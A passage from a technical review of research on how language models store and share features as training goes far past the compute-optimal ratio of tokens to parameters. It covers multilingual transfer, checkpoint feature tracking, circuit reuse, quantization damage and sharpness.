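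They also looked for this interference in the gradients, the directions in which training shifts the weights. They selected the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the comparison task, computed the direction that would most improve performance on the task, and measured the cosine similarity between that direction and each batch's update. On batches with task examples, the similarity was 0.08 in the 1B model and 0.04 in the 300M model. For the part of the update that came from ordinary text, it was 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model.

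Taken literally, a positive value would mean that the model was learning the task from ordinary text. Huang and colleagues attribute it to chance collisions, and the wide spread fits that explanation, since updates from ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons the task needed. The measurement covers one task and three model sizes. It shows that interference accompanies forgetting in small models, but not that it is the only cause.

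Forgetting limits what a longer run can do, because extra text contains more examples of a rare pattern but they are no closer together. Extra training improves skills that recur often enough for the model to retain them between examples, and the model's remaining capacity goes to refining common patterns.

Both the sharing and the packing view predict this for skills that are unlike anything common, so the OLMo experiment doesn't decide between them.

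### Cues in natural text

A proponent of the sharing view can reply that both studies removed the cues that would let a model connect related material, such as shared names or a web page that quotes one language inside another. Released models contain some features that respond to the same idea in several languages, so natural text must contain usable connections.

Experiments with real languages show how much shared tokens matter. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained bilingual models on English and one of six other languages. The models had 85 million parameters, not counting their token tables. In some models, the two languages shared the tokens they had in common. In others, every token of the second language had a separate ID, even if English had the same token. They then trained each model further, in English, to decide whether one sentence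 follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it in the second language.

With shared tokens, accuracy was 74.6 percent in Spanish, 69.4 percent in German and 61.3 percent in Arabic. Without them, it fell to 42.7, 35.0 and 32.9 percent. Guessing would give about 33 percent. English accuracy hardly changed.

Sharing a few tokens gave most of this benefit. Kallini and colleagues made some models that shared only the tokens with similar meanings in both languages, which make up only 10 to 20 percent of the text. These models did about as well as those with full sharing. For Spanish and German, even sharing only the tokens whose meanings differed most worked well. Schäfer and colleagues also found that a small proportion of shared tokens considerably improved a model with two cloned vocabularies.

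Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tracked one grammar rule rather than general ability. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb must agree with "dogs", not the nearer noun "donkey". They first trained small models on text that included sentences like this. Then they froze the layers and continued training the token tables on English without such sentences, where "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" fit equally well.

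When both stages used English with the same tokens, the revealing sentences raised accuracy on one test from 56.0 to 61.5 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. The gain was only 0.8 points when the second stage used a cloned vocabulary, but 5.8 points when the cloned vocabulary shared 1,000 tokens with the original. The model with 1,000 shared tokens initially behaved like the one with none and caught up later in training, so longer training did help when the vocabularies overlapped. But the gains were small even in the best case, and the models trained on fewer than ten tokens per parameter of text that they saw eight times.

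In real multilingual training, adding languages takes much less extra capacity than storing each one separately would. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of scaling laws for multilingual models, added the number of languages K to the loss law. The size term grows only as K^0.11, so it rises by about 16 percent when the number of languages quadruples. Serving four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them would take a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. A model that stored every language separately would need roughly four times the capacity.

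*ATLAS* reports that, in 2-billion-parameter models, pairs of languages interfered with each other slightly on average, though less when they shared a script. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones, where zero means that a second language neither helps nor hurts. These scores compare loss after 42 billion tokens of the target language alone, close to Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, so they don't show whether sharing grows during heavy overtraining.

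Howe and Wingate also compared shared and separate vocabularies on real languages, training models of 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. Joint training with an ordinary tokenizer did only slightly better than training with two separate vocabularies, and the difference shrank as training went on. These runs were short, and English and Chinese share few tokens.

The reply therefore explains why the cloned vocabularies stayed apart, but on its account merging depends on cues in the data, whereas on the sharing view it depends on the length of training. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) separated these causes more clearly in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*. They trained models of about 2 million parameters on invented facts about births and deaths, written in two artificial languages that shared names, cities and years. Every model recalled more than 99 percent of the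 facts in the language it had learned them in, but recall in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent, depending on the training data.

Models kept the two languages apart when the language was easy to recognize and useful for guessing the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often. Replacing whole-word tokens with single letters made the language harder to recognize and improved transfer between the languages. Balancing the cities and years across languages also improved transfer, even when no fact appeared in both. The separation appeared early in training, and how similarly a model represented the same fact in both languages predicted its later transfer.

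In this setting, Blum and colleagues found that neither ten times as many facts nor ten times as much training improved transfer. Their artificial languages consist only of fixed sentence patterns, so they lack the grammar and much of the vocabulary overlap that could connect real languages later in training. Still, the result shows that models can keep separate representations through long training even when the two languages share all their names and numbers.

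## What measurements inside models show as training continues

Experiments with cloned vocabularies and planted tasks test structure that researchers put into the training text. Researchers can study the effect of ordinary text by examining checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save at intervals during training. Few developers publish checkpoints, but some published runs extend from below Chinchilla's ratio to thousands of tokens per parameter.

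### What a model's activity keeps

Conklin and colleagues measured, across training checkpoints, how much a model's internal activity reveals about the text it has just read (complexity) and about the text that follows (expressivity). They call the ratio of expressivity to complexity optimality. Its maximum is 1, which a model would reach if its activity kept only what helps with prediction.

Both quantities are hard to estimate because the model produces a vector of thousands of numbers for every position in a text, in every layer. Conklin and colleagues scale each vector to the same length, so that only its direction matters, and choose 100 random reference directions. They then split each position among the references, giving the largest shares to the closest ones. From the combined shares of all positions, they calculate how widely the activity spreads, as an entropy between 0 and 1,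 where 1 means a perfectly even spread. They average this entropy over the layers.

Next, they group the positions by current token and measure the spread of activity within each group. If activity is similar at every position where the model reads "river", it reveals a lot about the token. Complexity is the overall spread minus the average spread within these groups. Expressivity is calculated the same way, but with positions grouped by the next token.

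In an invented example, the overall spread is 0.90, and the average spread is 0.60 among positions with the same current token and 0.70 among positions with the same next token. Complexity is then 0.30, expressivity is 0.20 and optimality is 0.67. If further training raises the average spread among positions with the same current token to 0.65, complexity falls to 0.25, expressivity stays at 0.20 and optimality rises to 0.80. The model has lost some information about the current token without losing any that helps it predict the next one.

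In OLMo2 7B, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. Around the time the loss began to level off, complexity started to fall while expressivity held steady, and this slow compression lasted for most of the run. Conklin and colleagues also grouped positions by two, three or four consecutive tokens, and with the longer groups, complexity and expressivity fell together. They suggest that the phrases before and after a given point are so alike in kind that a model can't compress one without compressing the other.

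Smaller models behaved differently. OLMo2 1B went through the first phase normally, but then its activity oscillated and drifted slowly away from the ideal ratio. Its activity also held more information about single tokens, and less about their context, than that of the larger models. SmolLM2 1.7B followed a similar path. The two smaller SmolLM2 models showed little compression, though their published checkpoints start late in the run.

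The pattern is less clear in Pythia, EleutherAI's family of research models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Pythia 1.4B compressed better late in training than OLMo2 1B did, while Pythia 6.9B was still in its first phase when training ended. Conklin and colleagues say 300 billion tokens is about 7 percent of the OLMo2 training data, which implies roughly 4 trillion tokens for OLMo2 7B.

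| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 300 billion | 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo2 7B | About 4 trillion | About 600 | Compresses |
| OLMo2 1B | 4 trillion | 3,300 | Oscillates and drifts away from the ideal |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 6,500 | Compresses somewhat, but never nears the ideal |
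| SmolLM2 360M | 4 trillion | 11,100 | Little compression |
| SmolLM2 135M | 2 trillion | 14,800 | Little compression |

(The ratio for OLMo2 1B uses its actual size of about 1.2 billion parameters.)

The models that compressed well had a few hundred tokens per parameter, and none of the models with thousands compressed well. Size alone can't explain this, because Pythia 1.4B compressed well and the larger SmolLM2 1.7B did not. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity, and that Pythia 1.4B succeeded because it had far less text to compress. But these seven models also differ in data, architecture and training recipe, so the pattern could be partly accidental.

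If heavy overtraining compressed the internal states of small models, the effect should appear in the bottom half of the table. But the method measures how much detail a model discards, not whether it reuses the same mechanism across tasks. A model with one addition mechanism for both digits and number words could keep the same information about a sum as a model with separate rules for each, and the estimator would give them the same scores.

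Conklin and colleagues also note that earlier researchers disputed the importance of the compression phase. In simpler networks, it can depend on the activation function, and some networks generalize without it.

Compression is correlated with ability. Across 47 released models, optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, while expressivity alone had almost none (0.08). The correlation held for mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge but not for following instructions. A correlation across finished models does not show how longer training would change any one of them.

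### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

To see what a model is adding or dropping, researchers have to recognize the same feature at different points in training. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. Training a separate one for each checkpoint produces unrelated lists. A crosscoder uses a single list for several checkpoints. Each feature has one strength on a given piece of text but a separate direction for each checkpoint, and a training penalty shrinks that direction almost to nothing at checkpoints where the feature is absent. Researchers can therefore use the length of the direction at each checkpoint to tell when a feature appears, grows and fades.

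Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the models mostly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens follow each other.

Each step processed about 2.1 million tokens, so by step 1,000 the small model had trained on 13 tokens per parameter and the large one on 0.3. If limited capacity triggered the change, the small model should have reached it much earlier. The shared timing suggests that features depend more on the number of updates, or on the learning rate schedule, than on how crowded the network is.

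Most features stayed once they had formed. Ge and colleagues found that the typical feature was present at more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 10,000 steps, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 could exceed 60 percent only by lasting almost to the end of training. This fits the packing view better than the sharing view, in which training should replace narrow features with broader ones.

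More complex features tended to arrive later. Ge and colleagues had a language model score the complexity of 100 features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex). The scores had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature peaked, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that support copying from earlier in the text, or that depend on the wider context, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. By step 100,000, the model had trained on only 30 tokens per parameter.

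The features behind a skill could also change while the skill persisted. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb must agree with "teachers". Pythia-160M first developed features for plural nouns, then features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Three of these features were each the largest contributor to agreement at different points in training. The model seems to have gradually refined a set of cues, though Ge and colleagues examined only one layer.

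*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M emerged, died and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1 percent of training than afterwards. About 50 features with stable histories formed a scaffold for the rest, and this scaffold was largely fixed by the end of that period. In Pythia-160M, that point comes at 19 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio, and the whole run ends at 1,900.

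Even at a slow rate, most of the turnover could come after the compute-optimal point. If the rate was constant after the first 1 percent of training, the early burst accounts for 40 units of change and the remaining 99 percent for 99 units, or about 70 percent of the total. This later turnover would, however, happen around a scaffold that no longer changes much.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) examined what the late changes consist of by comparing a few checkpoints each of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, whose runs ended at roughly 290, 3,000 and 340 tokens per parameter. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form, and how that effect divides among the checkpoints. A feature with shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82 matters mostly at the last checkpoint.

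In Pythia-1B, accuracy on verb agreement rose from chance to over 90 percent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, but the features behind it kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for the word "woman" and for particular strings, such as the "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion, the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. By 286 billion, it also had features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions".

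OLMo-1B is the more useful case here because it was studied up to about 3,000 tokens per parameter. Its accuracy mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, about 33 per parameter, but its internal activity kept changing until 3 trillion. More abstract grammatical features continued to appear in that period, such as one for plural nouns that describe jobs or skills. Among the feature studies, this is the best support for the sharing view, since one detector for a class of nouns can replace many detectors for single words.

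The support is limited, however. Bayazit and colleagues judged what each feature does by reading the text that activates it most. They acknowledge that this is partly subjective, and early features are harder to interpret than late ones. A detector for plural job nouns is broader than a detector for one word but narrower than a general procedure for agreement. Bayazit and colleagues also didn't test whether the new features freed any capacity.

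In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the crosscoder method to weights instead of activity. They studied the readout, the matrix that multiplies a language model's final activity to give a score for each possible next token. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and they followed every row through 32 checkpoints of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B.

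In all three Pythia models, the readout reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. That is 7 to 21 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and less than 0.5 for the largest, so again the timing doesn't follow the ratio. By step 1,000, a simple classifier could sort the rows of Pythia-160M's readout into all 35 categories of meaning that He and colleagues tested, such as nouns for animals.

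The later pattern varied between models. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, some readout features peaked early and faded, others persisted, and others emerged late. Nearly all readout features in Pythia-6.9B persisted, while most in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. These proportions are sensitive to the choice of checkpoints. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share of early-fading features in Pythia-1B dropped from 24 percent to 0.02 percent.

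A model's answers can be a misleading guide to when it learned a skill. At training step 512, a classifier could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's internal activity whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Its readout, which turns that activity into predictions, had not caught up. In four small test models, each with 31 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens, a higher learning rate for the readout closed this gap sooner but barely affected the final loss. After the early reorganization, each checkpoint's readout suited its own activity well, so this lag can't explain changes at hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter.

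### Features that serve several languages

BLOOM-1B was trained on many languages, so researchers can look directly for separate features merging into shared ones. After 6 billion tokens of training, Bayazit and colleagues found features specific to single languages, such as one for the main verb of an English sentence. The features shared across languages at that point mostly detected punctuation. Later checkpoints relied more on shared features, including one for the concept of a boss that responds to "chief", the Spanish "jefe" and their French and Hindi counterparts.

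Researchers tracked how much languages shared by listing the ten features that mattered most for verb agreement in each language and counting how many the languages had in common. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens and slightly lower at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. At 341 billion it was much higher, especially among languages in Latin script, although accuracy was about the same as at 55 billion. Hindi and Arabic kept more features of their own, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation or brackets.

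This is direct evidence that shared features can replace separate ones while accuracy stays flat, as the sharing view predicts. It covers 55 to about 340 tokens per parameter, whereas cloned vocabularies stayed separate at over 100,000 tokens per parameter. BLOOM's training text contained cues that the clones lacked, such as names and word stems that several languages spell alike, and the languages that shared the most cues merged the most.

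The measurement is limited to ten features per language from one middle layer at three checkpoints. The overlap first fell and then rose, so the trend rests mainly on the last checkpoint. Some shared features were already present at the first checkpoint, such as a detector for relative pronouns like "who" and "que" that mattered about equally at all three. Part of the growing overlap could therefore come from a shift in importance towards features that the languages already shared.

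Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared two models and found that the larger one shared a greater proportion of its features between languages. If limited capacity caused sharing, a smaller model should share more than a larger one trained on similar text. The extra token information in OLMo2 1B's activations also suggests that smaller models share less, because a representation that keeps more detail about exact tokens is further from one that works in any language.

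A defender of the sharing view could plausibly answer that the larger model was better at every language, and that a model must know two languages well before it can find what they have in common. But sharing would then depend on capacity. A small model might need much more text to build the shared version, or might be unable to build it however strong the pressure. The comparison can't separate these possibilities because it varies model size but not training length.

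### Whether circuits stay the same

If heavy training replaced rules of thumb with general mechanisms, the circuit for a task should change as tokens per parameter rise.

Tigges et al. (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. By the end, the smallest model had trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 110. They concluded that circuit analyses are consistent across training and model size, which gives no sign that overtrained models switch to a different kind of solution. He et al. object that some of the head scores were computed through the readout, which was still changing early in training. This objection affects the estimates of when circuits first appear more than the finding that they are stable later.

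Nikankin and colleagues observed arithmetic heuristics building up steadily in Pythia-6.9B, but that model's training stopped at 43 tokens per parameter, so the result is weak evidence about crowded networks. Their classification also assigns neurons to rules loosely. One neuron whose preferred outputs include "5", "05" and "005" counts under two rules, one for a digit pattern and one for results from 4 to 6. Such a neuron could be a small instance of reuse or just a crude detector that happens to fit both descriptions.

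Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined ten checkpoints from the 4-trillion-token training run of OLMo-2-1B, the model that did not compress late in training in Conklin and colleagues' measurements. The tasks included two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, school science questions and choosing which of two names should end a sentence.

For each example, they estimated how much each attention head and MLP block (the part of a layer that contains its neurons) contributed to the answer. To do this, they compared the model's activity on the example with its activity on an altered version that has a different answer. The 10 percent of these parts that contributed most formed the example's circuit. Parts that appeared in at least 95 percent of the examples' circuits formed the task's circuit. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the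 task's circuit. If each example's circuit has 27 parts and 9 of them belong to the task's circuit, reuse is 33 percent.

Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 percent depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, it stayed at or below 26 percent on every task.

| Point in training | Tokens per parameter | Reuse of parts within a task |
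|---|---|---|
| First 32 billion tokens | Up to 27 | 44 to 67% |
| 76 to 399 billion tokens | 63 to 330 | Largest drop |
| 399 billion to 4 trillion tokens | 330 to 3,300 | 0 to 26% |

Reuse across a task's examples fell as the model went from near Chinchilla's ratio of tokens per parameter to more than 100 times that. If a general mechanism had replaced separate rules, the model should have handled those examples more similarly, and reuse should have risen.

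The early peak may mean little, though, because the model answered most of these tasks at about chance level for most of the run, and a model that can't do a task may use the same general-purpose parts on every input. The decline would then reflect specialization, not the loss of a shared mechanism. The clearest case is the names task, where the model depended on its circuit from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage. Removing the circuit, which in this test included the top 30 percent of parts, lowered the model's accuracy by 50 to 70 percent more than removing a random set of the same size and type.

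Accuracy on three tests rose more in the last stage of training than in the long run before it. The developers ended training with short stretches of about 51 billion tokens of curated text, roughly 43 tokens per parameter, at a falling learning rate. Accuracy rose from 2 to 37 percent on two-digit addition, from 27 to 60 percent on the easier science questions, and from 38 to 98 percent on a multiple-choice task about colours. Li and Subramani think the curated text probably contained more material like the tests. For addition, at least, the earlier 3,300 tokens per parameter of mostly general text had produced hardly any working method, let alone a general one.

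### What overlap between circuits can show

Li and Subramani also compared circuits for different tasks in finished Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For this comparison, they counted a part as belonging to a task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of the examples.

At the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits for two tasks shared an average of 56 percent of the parts found in either. This overlap is poor evidence of a common mechanism, because removing a task's own circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks did. In the Gemma 2 models, the logic and names tasks had identical circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a 10 percent circuit has room for only about 24 parts, so the same blocks fill nearly all of it whatever the task.

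In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Of the three attention heads, one mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they are inactive. Such parts may do general work that any computation needs. Li and Subramani allow that such reuse could help a model generalize, but it doesn't mean that addition and science questions share an algorithm.

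By contrast, unrelated tasks had almost no individual neurons in common, and removing a task's own neurons hurt its performance 29 points more than removing other tasks' neurons. The neurons for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark, overlapped by 35 to 56 percent. Neuron overlap can therefore separate related tasks from unrelated ones, so the modest overlap that de Varda and colleagues found between digits and number words is more meaningful than a large overlap between whole blocks.

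The neurons also varied from one example to the next. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit, and addition was not among the tasks with the highest reuse. Low reuse fits a bag of heuristics, which would use different neurons for different sums, better than a single adder, which would presumably use many of the same neurons on every sum. It could also come from the cutoff, because the top 10 percent of neurons is more than 20,000 per example, and most of them probably matter very little.

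Any overlap figure also depends on how researchers find the circuits. Li and Subramani used two standard methods to estimate the importance of heads and blocks, and the two resulting circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23 percent. The circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more than that.

Circuits also depend on how a task is worded. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for different versions of the same task shared 30 to 66 percent of their most important connections on average. On a task that requires tracking which items go together, the circuit for one version of the prompt reproduced 39 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's behaviour on another version, while the circuit for that other version reproduced 93 percent. Two tasks whose circuits overlap by 40 percent may therefore be as closely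 related, by this measure, as two phrasings of one task.

Testing the sharing view requires measuring overlap between tasks at two points in training, one near 20 tokens per parameter and one in the thousands, with the same model, method and tasks. None of these circuit studies does this. Li and Subramani come closest, but they measured overlap between tasks only in finished models and followed only reuse within a task through training. Comparing their finished models wouldn't be a substitute, since Gemma, Llama and Qwen differ in data and architecture as well as in how long they trained. The necessary checkpoints exist for OLMo-2-1B, but its accuracy is near chance before the final stage, so a change in overlap would be meaningful for few tasks.

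## What happens when overtrained weights are altered

Researchers can alter a model's weights directly instead of identifying its circuits. They add noise to a trained model, round its weights or train it on new data, then measure how much worse it predicts ordinary text.

If heavy training stores more knowledge in each weight, the same disturbance to the weights should destroy more of it, so damage should grow with tokens per parameter. Damage did grow in early experiments, but later ones traced much of the growth to the learning rate. Growing damage would fit just as well with the view that heavy training produces shared mechanisms.

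### Rounding the weights

Developers usually train a model with 16 bits per weight. To save memory, they often round the finished weights to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. In the simplest method, the largest weight in a group sets the scale. Four bits allow 16 levels, so if the largest weight is 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3. More careful methods choose the rounding so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. If the model's predictions depended on the lost precision, the loss rises.

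Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured this damage in models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The smallest model reached about 870 tokens per parameter. Damage grew with the amount of training text at every model size, and on the same text larger models suffered less. They fitted the formula

damage = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P / 0.59)

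where D and N are the token and parameter counts, P is the number of bits left per weight and C is another fitted constant. Doubling the training text raises the damage by 42 percent, and doubling the parameters lowers it by 21 percent. Each further bit removed multiplies it by about 5.4. Because the two exponents differ, the damage isn't purely a matter of tokens per parameter. Doubling both text and parameters still raises it by 12 percent.

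The formula implies that past some point, more training makes the quantized model worse. Each extra token lowers the loss by less than the one before, while the damage from rounding keeps growing and eventually outweighs the gain. In the experiments, small models rounded to very few bits did get worse with more text. By the fitted constants, each additional bit kept multiplies the amount of text needed to reach this point by about five, so at 8 bits no realistic run would reach it. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, Kumar and colleagues expected the harm to become noticeable at around 5 bits and to dominate below that.

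They also trained models with quantization, rounding the weights during training so that the models could adapt to it. Training with fewer bits acts like training with fewer parameters, which should make later rounding more harmful. But the models also learned weights that tolerate rounding, and this effect was larger, so models trained at lower precision lost less when rounded further. The damage therefore depends on how the weights were disturbed during training, as well as on the amount of training text.

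Kumar and colleagues suggested that longer training compresses more information into the weights, which is close to the packing view. They found the same growth with three rounding methods and a second learning rate schedule. But both schedules lowered the learning rate gradually for most of the run, and this turned out to matter.

### Tokens or the learning rate

Some developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only in a short final stage, often called the cooldown. Researchers can use these runs to separate the effect of more text from the effect of a lower rate. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantized hundreds of checkpoints from open training runs of up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

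SmolLM3 is the clearest case. The damage from quantizing it rose quickly at the start of training, then stayed roughly level until about 10 trillion tokens, or 3,300 per parameter. When the learning rate fell, the damage jumped far above any earlier level.

To check that the cooldown was responsible, they trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens and gave copies of it a cooldown at several points, starting at 12 billion. The finished models all had similar damage, though they ranged from about 75 to 625 tokens per parameter. They also repeated the experiment of Kumar and colleagues with a constant learning rate and a cooldown. Damage stayed level in the 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly than before in a 70-million-parameter one. So the amount of training text has some effect of its own, at least in the smaller model, but much less than the 2024 formula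 implies.

The packing may well happen during the cooldown, when the loss also falls, as if smaller steps let the model store finer detail in its weights. But if a cooldown after 12 billion tokens has about the same effect as one after 82 billion, the packing doesn't come from heavy overtraining.

### Instruction tuning after a long run

Rounding changes every weight slightly, while instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model on example requests and answers, moves the weights in a more specific direction. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining.

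Before tuning, more pretraining always helped. After tuning on a dataset of conversations, the checkpoint with 3 trillion pretraining tokens (about 3,000 per parameter) scored lower than the one with 2.3 trillion (about 2,300), by 3 percent on a test of following instructions and 2 percent on the ARC science questions. On several general tests, it did only as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

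The decline did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so the larger model might need a longer run to show it. The 1-billion-parameter checkpoints all came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoints had trained on more text and also had a lower learning rate.

Springer and colleagues addressed part of this problem with controlled experiments. They trained separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. For the 30-million-parameter models, this was about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more harm to models trained for longer, and the extra harm eventually outweighed the improvement from longer training. The loss after adding noise therefore fell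 and then rose as pretraining got longer, and the rise began sooner with more noise.

Tuning the models on mathematics, code, question answering and text classification gave the same pattern when the learning rate was fixed. Choosing the best rate for each checkpoint solved the problem on some datasets but not others. After tuning on code, for example, models with very long pretraining still forgot more of what they had learned from general web text than models with less pretraining did. Tuning moved the weights about equally far whatever the length of pretraining, so larger changes didn't cause the extra harm.

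These runs all end at the same learning rate, so a difference in the final rate can't be the cause. But when the rate falls gradually, a longer run also takes more steps at low rates near the final one, and that could be the cause.

Springer and colleagues also proved that sensitivity to weight changes must grow as a simple linear network trains. The network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but random noise in the weights then adds a penalty of c × s, where c depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. For example, if c were 0.3, a feature of strength 0.5 would lower the loss by 0.25 and add a penalty of 0.15, so it would be worth learning. A feature of strength 0.2 would lower the loss by 0.04 and add a penalty of 0.06, so stopping training before the network learned it would give a lower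 loss under noise.

This is the packing view in mathematical form, since every new feature is one more separate thing for noise to damage. But the model assumes that features are separate, so the proof can't show whether features in a language model build on each other.

### Sharpness

Researchers call a solution sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights move away from it. For small changes, the rise in loss is about half the curvature in the direction of movement times the square of the distance moved, so doubling the distance quadruples the rise.

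The learning rate limits how sharp a solution can get. If a weight is at distance x from the bottom of a valley with curvature h, one step at learning rate η moves it to x × (1 − ηh). When ηh is greater than 2, the step overshoots and leaves the weight further from the bottom than it started. Training therefore can't settle in valleys with curvature above roughly 2/η, and lowering the rate lets it settle in narrower ones. The limit is only approximate for language models, which are trained with small batches and more complicated optimizers.

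Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, connected this limit to the results on instruction tuning. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much a model's predictions changed. In SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, both trained with a constant learning rate followed by a cooldown, sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell and then rose steeply. From exactly that point in training, SmolLM3 also lost much more general ability when it was instruction-tuned. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

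They also tested whether limited capacity could explain the forgetting, since a full model might have to give up old knowledge to make room for new. They tuned the same models at different learning rates and compared them at the same loss on the tuning data. The models tuned at higher rates had forgotten more, although they had the same capacity. Capacity may still play a part, but it can't account for that difference.

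A more direct test is to change sharpness while keeping the amount of text the same. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, some with standard training and others with a method that favours flat solutions. At each step, this method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the update there, and applies it to the original weights.

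With standard training, damage again grew as the models saw more tokens. In the 60-million-parameter models trained longest, on about 3,200 tokens per parameter, 4-bit rounding did between a third and a half as much damage with the flat method as with standard training. After tuning on code, loss on web text rose by about 0.1 in the flat models and 0.5 in the standard ones. The flat models also forgot less than standard models that had the same loss before tuning.

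This last comparison is the strongest evidence here against using fragility to measure how densely a model stores information. Two models that predict text equally well have presumably learned a similar amount, yet one can be much more fragile than the other. However, equal loss doesn't guarantee that they learned the same things.

The flat method also helped when it was used only after standard pretraining. Watts and colleagues used it to train OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens after the model's first 4 trillion, in place of the usual final stage. Compared with the model given the usual final stage, the resulting model lost 40 percent less performance under 4-bit rounding and 31 percent less after tuning on mathematics, although its average score before these changes was almost the same (42.9 against 43.2). It did not forget less after tuning on a music dataset. About 1 percent more training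 seems unlikely to have unpacked what the model stored during the first 4 trillion tokens, but it could plausibly have moved the weights to a flatter place nearby.

| Model | Training | Tokens per parameter | Damage from quantization | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | Rate falls gradually | 50 to 870 | Grows | Kumar and colleagues |
| 160 million parameters | Constant rate, then cooldown | 75 to 625 | About the same after every cooldown | Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues |
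| SmolLM3 | Constant rate | Up to 3,300 | Rises early, then roughly level | Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | Cooldown | 3,300 to 3,700 | Jumps | Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues |
| 60 million parameters | Rate falls gradually | 200 to 3,200 | Grows | Watts and colleagues |
| 60 million parameters | Rate falls gradually, flat method | 200 to 3,200 | Two to three times smaller in the longest runs | Watts and colleagues |

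Sharpness is also only a partial explanation. Springer and colleagues found that large disturbances raised the loss well above what the curvature predicted, whereas Watts and colleagues found that the curvature usually overestimated the damage. The two groups tuned their models on different data, which may explain the disagreement, but curvature at the starting weights is only a rough guide to the effect of larger changes.

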